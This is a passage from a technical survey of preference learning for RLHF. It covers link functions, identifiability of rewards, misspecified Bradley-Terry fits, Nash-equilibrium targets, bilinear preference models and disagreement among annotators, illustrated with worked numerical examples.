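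An even simpler choice is a linear link, which sets the win probability to ½ plus the reward difference, clipped to [0, 1]. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses this link to turn a comparison problem into an ordinary linear bandit. As long as reward differences stay within ±½, subtracting ½ from a label gives a noisy measurement of the reward difference, so least squares replaces logistic regression.

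The table compares the three links, with the Gaussian and linear ones rescaled to be close to the logistic near zero.

| Link | Win rate at a difference of 1 | Win rate at 3 | One over the slope at 0 | One over the slope at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, σ(w) | 73.1% | 95.3% | 4 | 22,000 |
| Gaussian, Φ(w/1.7) | 72.2% | 96.1% | 4.3 | 140 million |
| Linear, ½ + w/4, cut off at 0 and 1 | 75% | 100% | 4 | infinite |

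The logistic and Gaussian curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so thousands of labels on a pair may not be enough to tell them apart. But for rewards within ±5, switching from the logistic to the Gaussian link raises κ from 22,000 to 140 million, because at a difference of 10 the worse response wins only about one comparison in 500 million. The bounds depend heavily on the part of the link where people's choices provide the least evidence.

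The link must equal ½ at zero and its slope must stay between two positive limits, as with the logistic link. The linear link's slope is positive only while no reward difference exceeds 2 on the table's scale. Li and colleagues' one-pass update also requires the slope to change gradually. Near a difference of 10, changing the difference by 1 changes the slope of Thurstone's Gaussian link by a factor of about 27, compared with at most e for the logistic link. The quadratic approximation in their proof would therefore be much less accurate under Thurstone's model if reward differences were large.

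Wang and colleagues show that, when the link is known, any reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can learn from comparisons. An interface between the algorithm and the labellers keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a response, the interface returns the value these functions give if they nearly agree. Otherwise, labellers compare the response with a fixed reference many times, and the interface applies the inverse of the link to the win rate. Under the logistic link, for example, a win rate of 62% means a reward about 0.49 above the reference's.

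The number of queries depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how many samples the algorithm uses, but it grows with κ², which is about 480 million for rewards within ±5. The reference is the output of a random policy, so good responses will beat it almost every time, and those comparisons are the least informative about how much better the responses are. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues have since removed κ from the leading term of the regret in bandits.

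### When nobody knows the link

Without the link, the interface can't convert win rates into rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, even from the exact probability of every choice.

Their example has three outcomes. People prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another increasing link, made of straight pieces, explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now suppose the learner must choose between getting the second outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the first outcome 61% of the time and the third 39% of the time. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic rewards and +0.005 under the others, while the sure outcome is worth 0 under both. So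 the link decides which is better, and no number of comparisons can reveal the link. (The published proof has the 61% and 39% the other way round, which makes the sure outcome better under both links. The argument works with the weights exchanged.)

The result depends on including a gamble, because both links put the three outcomes in the same order. A learner that only has to find the best response to each prompt only has to know that order, which any increasing link preserves. The result also depends on having just three outcomes. If the rewards of the available responses filled an interval, the comparison probabilities would determine the link up to a change of scale, because a lead of 2w has to equal two successive leads of w. Finally, the two values differ by only 0.03, and the example works only if the gamble's chance of the first outcome is between 60% and 62%.

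The KL penalty makes the size of rewards matter even when no gamble is involved. If the reference model produces the three outcomes equally often and η = 1, the optimal policy produces the best outcome 65% of the time under the logistic rewards and 41% of the time under the other rewards. Most of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards, which a developer can correct for by tuning η.

Noiseless labels leave the rewards even less determined. If people always prefer the first outcome to the second and the second to the third, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 and rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 both fit perfectly. But an even gamble between the first and third outcomes is worse than the second outcome under the first set of rewards and better under the second. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) shows that two games can produce identical comparisons while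 the same sequence of play has zero regret in one and regret proportional to T in the other. Mistakes that are equally likely for every pair don't help. The learner can measure rewards only because people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) changes the policy slightly, uses comparisons to estimate whether the value went up or down, and moves in the better direction, so it never needs to measure the rewards or know the formula for the link. The gamble example shows that this can't find the best policy in every problem. It should work where the policy with the higher average reward also wins more than half of the comparisons, which holds when a policy's outcomes vary little.

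### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers under the wrong rule

Most developers fit Bradley-Terry without knowing whether it holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get. They begin with the data, a collection of prompts each with a winning and a losing response. If the winner and loser are independent draws from two distributions p₊ and p₋ for each prompt, then Bradley-Terry describes the data exactly, with reward

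r(x, a) = log(p₊(a | x) / p₋(a | x)).

Conversely, whenever Bradley-Terry holds, some pair of independent distributions produces the same choice probabilities.

A developer can make Bradley-Terry hold by design, for instance by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. But the reward then measures how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one. A response that the strong model produces 2% of the time and the weak one 0.5% of the time gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, whatever people think of it. So a good fit to Bradley-Terry is not evidence that the reward captures human preferences. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that Bradley-Terry may fail when one response is an edited version of the other, because the two are then far from independent.

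When the rule is wrong, the fit still converges. They show that minimising the Bradley-Terry log-loss is the same as minimising

the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability).

When true preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it gives the closest Bradley-Terry model to the truth, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. This is a serious problem for an online learner, because its policy determines which pairs the labellers see.

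Suppose A′ is answer A with an obvious typo corrected, and answer B takes a different approach. People prefer A′ to A 95% of the time, but they are evenly split between B and either version of A. No Bradley-Terry reward fits these preferences, because A′ would have to score 2.94 higher than A while B scored the same as both. The table gives the best Bradley-Terry fit for three ways of collecting the data, with unlimited labels.

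| How often labellers compare A′ with A, relative to each other pair | Predicted: A′ beats A | Predicted: A′ beats B | Change in the odds of A′ against B at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 57% | 54% | × 2 |
| Equally often | 79% | 66% | × 28 |
| Ten times as often | 92% | 78% | × 490 |
| True preferences | 95% | 50% | none |

People's preferences are the same in every row, yet the policy's bias towards A′ over B grows from a factor of 2 to 490. A policy that settles on one style of answer will produce mostly small variations on it, which moves the data towards the third row. The confidence set narrows around the fit to the current mixture of pairs, and that fit changes when the mixture does.

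Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network. They built one set of choice probabilities that follows Bradley-Terry and another that doesn't, with the same closest Bradley-Terry reward for both. With 131,072 comparisons, both fits came close to that reward. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 when they didn't, so most of the larger error comes from the wrong rule. Because the two sets share the same closest reward by design, the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how far a real violation of Bradley-Terry would move the reward.

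They also trained four linear rewards on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the reward trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of comparisons matters, although the datasets also differ in who labelled them, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

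### Training a classifier instead

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because picking the best of several samples gives the same answer after any increasing transformation of the reward. They call this order consistency, and it lets them drop the pairwise structure. They treat each response as a separate example and label it 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the response's features, and use its score before conversion to a probability as the reward. This works with standard tools such as gradient-boosted decision trees, which don't fit naturally into a Bradley-Terry loss.

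Sun and colleagues' guarantee for order consistency applies only if the model's ranking agrees with more than 85% of new labels, which no model can achieve when labellers are wrong a third of the time. The case for the classifier is therefore mainly experimental. They ran more than 12,000 training runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with responses from six versions of the Gemma and Llama 3 models. Existing reward models served as annotators and labelled each pair correctly with probability σ(b × reward gap). Raising b from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and the annotator's reward model scored the choice.

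The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their advantage held for training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. But Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that classifiers are more robust to noisy annotation.

However, the simulated annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with the true reward multiplied by b, so the experiments don't test what happens when the choice rule is wrong. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the two methods behave with limited, noisy data. Best-of-500 selection also tests only the order of the top responses. A developer who trains a policy with a KL penalty needs the sizes of the rewards too, and order consistency doesn't guarantee that those are right.

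They also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. Under their rule, labels are more accurate when the reward gap is larger. A reward model can score any two responses on one scale, but people may find it much harder to say whether a proof is better than an unrelated poem. The experiments don't measure this difficulty.

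The classifier ignores the opponent, which creates another difficulty in online training. Suppose that early in training labellers compare a response of reward 1 with responses of reward −1, and it wins 88% of the time. Later they compare it equally often with responses of reward 2, and it wins 27% of the time. Its overall win rate is 57%, so the classifier gives it a score of 0.30. A better response, with reward 1.5, appears only in the later stage, where it wins 38% of the time against responses of reward 2 and gets a score of −0.50. The classifier therefore ranks the worse response higher. Bradley-Terry would rank them correctly because it takes each opponent's reward into account. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the responses for each run came from one fixed model, so opponents didn't improve during training and this problem could not appear.

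## Drop the reward and learn the preferences themselves

Every choice rule in the previous section relies on a reward, so none can describe a cycle like the one in the second section, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time.

A Bradley-Terry fit does not reveal the problem. When labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards reproduce each response's total number of wins. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal rewards reproduce these totals, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels there are.

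The fit also depends on how often each pair is compared and on whether a response has near-copies, neither of which should matter. If labellers compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted rewards predict that A beats C 59% of the time, although people prefer C 70% of the time. If the data are balanced but include A′, a near-copy of A that ties with it and has the same record against B and C, the fit puts C ahead of B by 0.40, because C now beats two versions of A and B loses to both. At η = 5, this multiplies the odds of C over B by 7.5.

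A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) cites psychological evidence that people's choices can form cycles, and adds that pooling diverse groups makes the problem worse. It also notes that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of real preference labels. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry, because labels are noisy. If the two responses in every pair differed by a reward of 1, even the true Bradley-Terry model would predict only 73% of labels correctly.

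A general preference model instead gives every pair of responses its own win probability P(a beats b). The only constraint is that P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) sum to one.

### The policy that no other policy beats

Without a reward, the nearest equivalent of a best response is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response more than half the time. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes that one exists, as does most earlier work on learning from comparisons without rewards, but the cycle has no Condorcet winner.

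A policy can mix responses, however. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities that a policy gives to the three responses. Against this policy, always answering C wins

½ + 0.2 (p_A − p_B)

of comparisons, so the policy is safe from C only if p_A is at most p_B. In the same way, it is safe from A only if p_B is at most p_C, and safe from B only if p_C is at most p_A. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal. The uniform policy ties with every response, and therefore with every mixture of responses.

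A policy that no other policy beats more than half the time is a Nash equilibrium policy, also known as a von Neumann winner. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) implies that one always exists when the number of responses is finite. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always plays it, so under Bradley-Terry the target is still the response with the highest reward. Adding a near-copy of a response doesn't distort the equilibrium. If A′ is added to the cycle, A and A′ share a third of the probability, and B and C keep a third each.

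Dudík and colleagues studied this target in 2015 for bandits with a finite set of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with extending it to reinforcement learning from preferences, by reducing the problem to finding equilibria in a game with numerical rewards. Munos and colleagues then adapted it to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model and studies how to compute the equilibrium when the preference probabilities are known. Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked on control tasks without the penalty, and assumed that the learner observes the win probability rather than a yes-or-no label. Ye and colleagues studied how many labels a learner needs to estimate the preferences and find the penalised equilibrium at the same time.

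The penalised game gives policy π, playing against π′, the score

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Each player pays for its own distance from the reference model. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty guarantees that the equilibrium is unique. It satisfies

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η P(a beats π*)).

This looks like the formula for the optimal policy under a reward, but π* now appears on both sides, because how good a response is depends on the responses it is compared with.

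Suppose the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The balanced Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so a learner that uses it stays at the reference model, which loses to C 64% of the time. At η = 50, the equilibrium policy plays A 35% of the time, B 26% and C 39%, and no response beats it more than 52% of the time. At η = 5, it still plays A 73% of the time. But a wrong model of preferences doesn't always produce a bad policy. If the reference model had been uniform, the Bradley-Terry learner would have started at the equilibrium, despite being wrong about every pair.

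The two objectives also differ when Bradley-Terry holds, because a win probability cannot exceed 1 but a reward can. In the first section's example with rewards of 1 and 0, maximising the penalised reward at η = 5 raises the better response's share from 10% to 94%, while the equilibrium policy gives it only 26%. The equilibrium policy reaches 94% when η is about 22. Ye and colleagues say they use win probabilities mostly for historical reasons, and they expect their analysis to carry over to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), with small changes. Using log-odds would make the two objectives coincide whenever Bradley-Terry holds.

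### What the learner estimates and how it is scored

Without a reward model, the learner has to estimate a function of two responses. For 100 responses to one prompt, a reward model has 99 reward differences to learn, while a general preference model has 4,950 win probabilities. A learner that only has to find a Condorcet winner doesn't need to learn them all. If the winner beats response D only 51% of the time, confirming this takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons. But if D also loses to another response 90% of the time, a few dozen comparisons of that pair are enough to rule D out. Saad and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for such strong opponents, and prove that the number of comparisons their bound allots to the search is unavoidable. Under Bradley-Terry no search is necessary, because the best response is every other response's strongest opponent.

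Regret needs a new definition as well. The value of the penalised game at its equilibrium is always ½, so the natural measure of a policy's shortfall is

gap(π) = ½ − (the lowest J(π, π′) over all opponents π′).

In the cycle without a penalty, the gap to the best opposing policy is 0.2 for always answering A, 0.1 for an even mix of A and B, and 0 for the uniform policy. Under Bradley-Terry, a response whose reward is 1 below the best has a gap of 0.23.

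Data collected in advance is even less likely to be adequate under this definition. A learner that maximises a reward needs data on responses like those of the best policy, but one that aims for an equilibrium needs comparisons of the equilibrium policy with every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that any existing dataset provides this. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between instruction-tuned Gemma models with seven billion and two billion weights, which means that the smaller model almost never produces the larger one's typical responses.

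In each round, their online algorithm fits a preference function to all the labels so far, computes the equilibrium policy for that function, and picks a second policy as the opponent. The opponent is the policy whose comparisons with the first are most uncertain, meaning that some function in the class nearly agrees with the current estimate on past data but disagrees strongly about those comparisons. The algorithm then collects a batch of comparisons between the two policies. The squared uncertainties over all rounds sum to at most the eluder coefficient, a close relative of the eluder dimension. After twice that many rounds, at least one round must therefore have had low uncertainty, and the theorem bounds the gap of the equilibrium policy from that round by ε.

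If the class contains the true preference function and has N functions in all, T rounds require batches of

m = 18 T log(2TN/δ) / ε²

comparisons. With an eluder coefficient of 20, 1,000 candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 40 rounds of about a million comparisons each. The theorem also doesn't identify the good round. The algorithm picks one using a validation set, but a validation set shows how a policy does against particular opponents, and the gap depends on the worst opponent.

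Ye and colleagues ran a simplified version for three rounds on a 7-billion-weight model, with a preference model based on Llama-3-8B supplying the labels. The resulting policy beat one trained offline on the same kind of labels in 78% of comparisons. Most of that gain probably comes from collecting new data. Two offline baselines, one with Bradley-Terry and one without, had win rates of 9.33% and 9.36% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, while the online policy scored 17.67%.

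They also compared a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores each response separately, with a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Both were trained from Llama-3-8B on the same data. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs, the pairwise model got 94.8% of reasoning pairs right and the reward model 87.8%. The two models were within two points of each other on the chat and safety categories. The gap on reasoning is not evidence of cyclic preferences, because reading two solutions side by side makes it easier to spot the step where they diverge, even when one is simply correct and the other wrong.

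### A bilinear model of preferences

A model that reads two responses together has to process every pair separately, which for 8 responses means 28 passes instead of 8. It may also favour whichever response comes first, so its probabilities for the two orders need not sum to one. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid both problems with a model that needs only one feature vector per response. The generalised bilinear preference model sets

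P(a beats b) = μ(φ(x, a)·Θφ(x, b)),

where μ is a known link function, such as the logistic one, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix. Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry in row j and column k is minus the entry in row k and column j. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the sign of the score, so the two win probabilities sum to one and every response ties with itself.

With two features, a skew-symmetric matrix has only one free number, its scale s:

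Θ = s × [0, 1; −1, 0].

If both feature vectors have length 1, the score of a against b is s times the sine of the angle from a to b. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120 degrees, which has a sine of 0.866. With s = 0.978, all three scores are 0.847, which the logistic function turns into 70%, so the model reproduces the cycle exactly.

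The same model covers linear Bradley-Terry rewards. If we add a feature that equals 1 for every response, and the only non-zero entries of Θ are the reward weights θ* in the last column and −θ* in the last row, the score is the reward difference θ*·φ(x, a) − θ*·φ(x, b). This matrix has rank 2, as does the matrix for the cycle. A skew-symmetric matrix of rank 2r is a sum of r skew-symmetric matrices of rank 2, so a matrix of rank 4 could combine one ordinary reward with one cycle. Low rank also leaves fewer parameters to estimate. With 4,096 features, a general skew-symmetric matrix has 8.4 million, and one of rank 2 has only about 8,000.

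General function classes don't benefit from low rank. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a linear link, the eluder dimension of the model is at least of order d²/2 even if the rank is 2. A matrix of rank 2 can be zero except for the interaction between a single pair of features, so a learner that has checked every pair but one could still be wrong about the last. This is again a worst case, and it means that the theorem of Ye and colleagues does not improve when the true matrix has low rank.

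### Why the gap shrinks with the square of the error

The main result in the paper concerns a learner that estimates Θ and plays the equilibrium policy of the estimated game. Let e be the size of the estimation error, measured as the root mean square length of (Θ − Θ̂)φ over the responses that this policy gives. With a KL penalty and the logistic link, the policy's gap is at most

(η/8 + ¼) e².

If e = 0.1 and η = 5, this is 0.009, and halving the error divides it by four. Without the penalty, the bound is proportional to e, so halving the error only halves it.

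The proof compares the estimated game with the true one. Let π̂ be the learner's policy and π̃ its strongest opponent in the true game. In the estimated game, π̂ is an equilibrium policy, so it scores at least ½ against π̃. Its gap X is therefore at most the difference between its scores against π̃ in the two games. The KL terms are the same in both games and cancel, leaving only the error in the predicted win rate of π̂ over π̃.

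By skew-symmetry, π̂ has a win rate of ½ against itself in both games, so the estimated win rate has no error there. The error is therefore small against an opponent π̃ that is close to π̂. To first order, it is at most a constant times e × D, where D measures how far π̃ is from π̂.

The penalty limits how large D can be. An opponent that moves away from π̂ pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance, and π̃ accepts this cost only if it is worthwhile, which gives D² ≤ 2ηX. Putting the steps together, for the logistic link,

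X ≤ ¼ e √(2ηX) + ⅛ e².

The gap appears on both sides, and solving for it gives the bound above. The KL penalty matters here only because it grows at least quadratically with distance. Any other penalty with this property, called strong convexity, gives the same result with a different constant.

In the second section's standard proof, the regret bound is a sum of the uncertainties u_t, and that sum can grow like √T. Here the bound uses the sum of their squares, which is at most a multiple of log T by the elliptical potential lemma. The score φ(x, a)·Θφ(x, b) is linear in the d² products of a feature of a and a feature of b, so the lemma applies with d² in place of d. The squared radius of the confidence set and the sum of squared uncertainties are then each of order d² log T, so their product is of order d⁴ (log T)².

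### Two algorithms and the diversity they need

Lee and colleagues use this result to bound the regret of two algorithms. Greedy sampling re-estimates Θ after every label, computes the equilibrium policy for the estimate, and draws one response from that policy and the other from a fixed exploration policy ρ. Explore-then-commit draws both responses from ρ for T₀ rounds, then estimates Θ once with a penalty that favours low rank. After that, it draws both responses from the equilibrium policy for that estimate.

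The exploration policy is necessary because the best opponent could differ from the learner's policy in any direction, and the learner has to know its win rates in all of them. The feature diversity assumption is that ρ covers every direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ρ is at least some C > 0. If the features of ρ's responses are (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time, the smallest eigenvalue is ½. If they are always (1, 0), it is zero, so the assumption fails and the bounds give no guarantee.

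The table gives the bounds with κ as the largest inverse slope, omitting constants and powers of log d.

| Algorithm | Regret with the penalty | Regret without it | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | ηκd⁴ (log T)² / C | d²√(κT/C) log T | the first only |
| Explore-then-commit | κ√(ηrT) / C² | (κ²rT²/C⁴)^(1/3) | the first, and at most double for both |

The explore-then-commit rates come from choosing how long to explore. Exploring for T₀ rounds adds at most about T₀ to the regret. The resulting estimate has a squared error of order r/T₀, so with the penalty each remaining round adds about ηr/T₀. The total, T₀ + ηrT/T₀, is smallest when T₀ is √(ηrT). With a million rounds, η = 5 and r = 1, and ignoring κ and C, the learner would explore for about 2,200 rounds. Without the penalty, each later round adds about √(r/T₀), and the learner would explore for about 10,000 rounds.

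Greedy sampling's bound of order ηd⁴ (log T)² looks much stronger, but it counts only the first response. The second response is drawn from ρ and never improves, so if its gap averages 0.2, the uncounted regret is 0.2T. Li and colleagues count both responses to rule this out. The uncounted regret matters less if paid labellers see the responses than if users do, but the learner is still not fully greedy, because it uses half its responses for exploration.

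The diversity constant C depends on d. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues of the average of φφᵀ sum to at most 1, and the smallest, which bounds C, is at most 1/d. An earlier version of the paper treated C as close to 1, which is impossible for d above 1. The current version states that 1/C is at least d, but the abstract of the conference version by Lee and colleagues still describes the explore-then-commit bound as free of polynomial factors in d. With C = 1/d, the bound's factor of 1/C² is d², or about 17 million for 4,096 features. The theorem also requires the number of rounds to be at least of order κ²rd/C⁴, which is d⁵ in the best case, or more than 10¹⁸ comparisons for 4,096 features. Even with 10 features, η = 5 and κ = 4, the penalised bound for greedy sampling does not fall below the largest possible regret until about 1.5 billion rounds. The low rank does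 help, but at these sizes the factors of d from covering the feature space outweigh its benefit.

Lee and colleagues argue that the diversity assumption is plausible in practice because developers already draw responses from several models and at several temperatures, which makes the responses more varied. However, more varied wording doesn't guarantee variety in every feature. A developer can check for this by computing the smallest eigenvalue on a sample of responses. A developer can also learn an exploration policy with overhead that doesn't grow with T, but only if the prompts themselves reach every direction. Wu and colleagues give a greedy bound without the diversity assumption, but it includes a factor exponential in η.

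Finally, the feature map φ is still known and fixed, so the bilinear model resolves only one of the two questions that Li and colleagues left open. Suppose a training update moves C's feature vector from 240 to 180 degrees. The sine of 180 degrees is zero, so the model now predicts a tie between A and C, whatever the value of s, and a 2 × 2 matrix cannot represent the cycle again, however much data is relabelled. The matrix that tracks uncertainty goes out of date as V does, and it is larger, with d² rows and columns. Like other results for general function classes, the theorem of Ye and colleagues allows features to change, but N and the eluder coefficient are then enormous.

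### The cost of solving the game

Both of Lee and colleagues' algorithms, like that of Ye and colleagues, assume an oracle that returns the equilibrium policy for any estimated preference function. Greedy sampling calls this oracle after every label. With a reward, a developer can approximate the penalised optimum by scoring a batch of responses, but the equilibrium formula has π* on both sides, so the developer has to solve it iteratively.

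The obvious method is to repeatedly replace the current policy with the best reply to it. Without a penalty, this cycles forever, because the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. With a penalty and a uniform reference model, it converges for the 70% cycle only if η is below about 8.7. At η = 5, a small deviation from the equilibrium shrinks by 42% at each step, but at η = 20 it more than doubles. If each update instead moves only a tenth of the way to the best reply (on a logarithmic scale), the deviation shrinks by about 7% per step even at η = 20.

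Practical methods take small steps of this kind. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses policy gradients, which shift the policy towards responses that beat its opponent. The win probabilities can come from a learned preference model. Labellers can instead supply each comparison directly, which avoids the model's errors but requires people to be available throughout training. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image generators. It keeps each new policy close to both the reference model and the previous policy, and reports better results than existing preference-based methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two open image models.

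But their method replaces the exact update, which needs each image's average win rate against the previous policy, with a logistic loss on pairs of images. This loss depends on the difference between the two images' scores, so each step fits a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from the current policy. The method can account for cycles only by refitting repeatedly as the opponent changes. Ye and colleagues' implementation has a similar weakness, because it chooses the second response through a knockout tournament between four samples. If A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the result depends on the order of the matches. C is the likeliest winner if A meets B first, but A is the likeliest if B meets C first. None of these approximations has a bound on its distance from the equilibrium, and the regret guarantees apply only to the exact solution.

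Whether dropping the reward is worth the extra comparisons depends on how common and how strong preference cycles are. If there are none, the unpenalised equilibrium policy is to give the best response, and a learner that assumes a linear reward finds it with regret of order d√T, compared with d²√T or more for the bilinear model. By these bounds, with 4,096 features the bilinear learner would need about 17 million times as many comparisons to reach the same average regret. Ignoring weak cycles also does little harm. If each response in the cycle beat the next only 55% of the time, always answering A would have a gap of just 0.05. A later section covers the measured rates of intransitivity in real preferences.

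## Account for annotators who disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B by a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 4. Each annotator follows Bradley-Terry exactly, so someone in the majority picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and someone in the minority picks it with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. When a developer pools their labels, A wins with probability

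0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

The average reward is higher for B by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels puts A ahead by 0.07, and more labels increase the learner's confidence in A. The sign flips because the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows, so the minority's gap, though four times the majority's, moves the choice probability only about twice as far from one half.

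### Why the mixture is not Bradley-Terry

With two responses, some Bradley-Terry reward fits any win rate, so the pooled data show no sign of disagreement. Suppose the majority's rewards for A, B and a third response C are 1, 0 and −3, and the minority's are 0, 4 and 2. A still beats B 51.7% of the time, but B beats C 93.1% of the time and A beats C only 72.3%. Under Bradley-Terry, or any other model with an increasing link, the response that wins head to head must also do at least as well against every third response. Therefore, no single reward can reproduce the pooled choices, even though each annotator's choices follow one.

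Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward model still ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other responses. In the example, B comes first, 0.27 ahead of A, because it does so well against C.

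*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) points out that this ranking, like those from other misspecified fits, changes with the mix of responses in the data. If C makes up less than about 8% of the sampled responses, the fit puts A ahead of B. An online learner may start with all three responses equally common, learn that C is the worst, and stop producing it. If the reward model is fitted to recent comparisons, the order of A and B then flips, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

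Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's rewards from its answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then looked for such flips. Changing only how often each option appears could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. Real opinions can therefore produce flips, but survey options are not chatbot responses, so these figures don't establish how common flips are in RLHF.

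Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when annotators disagree, the pooled fit ranks responses by average reward if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because the deviations are larger for B than for A and depend on the group.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

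A united population, in which everybody prefers A by 0.07, also picks A 51.7% of the time. Without annotator identities, a learner gets identical data from this population and the divided one, so it has to behave the same way in both. If it shows B in a fraction q of rounds, its regret per round in average reward is 0.5(1 − q) in the divided population and 0.07q in the united one. No value of q brings both below 0.06, so in at least one population the regret grows in proportion to T.

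Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each annotator's choices are noiseless, comparisons alone cannot always identify the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice model, including Bradley-Terry.

A second label from the same person helps distinguish the divided population from the united one. If each annotator judges A against B twice, independently, both labels favor A in 37% of cases in the divided population and 27% in the united one. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much reward gaps vary between annotators, then correct the fit accordingly. Their correction is an approximation for mild disagreement. In the example, B's true lead is 0.5, but their formulas allow a lead of 0.12 or 1.9 for A, or 2.0 for B.

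They also give an exact method. It collects a label from every type of annotator on the same pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. With one annotator from each group in the example, when the two agree, the log-odds that they chose A are 1 − 4 = −3, the sum of the two reward gaps. But this counts the groups equally. To weight them 70 to 30, the developer would need seven annotators from the majority and three from the minority, and all ten would agree on about one pair in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such labels and converges to the right policy must discard the disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding these labels, but the developer has to know each annotator's type.

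Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher than the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method helps find contested responses, but it doesn't recover the average reward. It treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same annotator judges both responses.

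### Rival targets

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of that group's choices, but it can change which response is best under a rule that maximises the reward of the worse-off group. Suppose the majority's rewards for responses A and B are 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0 and 4. The two responses tie under this rule, but adding 1 to the majority's rewards makes B better, and adding 1 to the minority's instead makes A better. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem.

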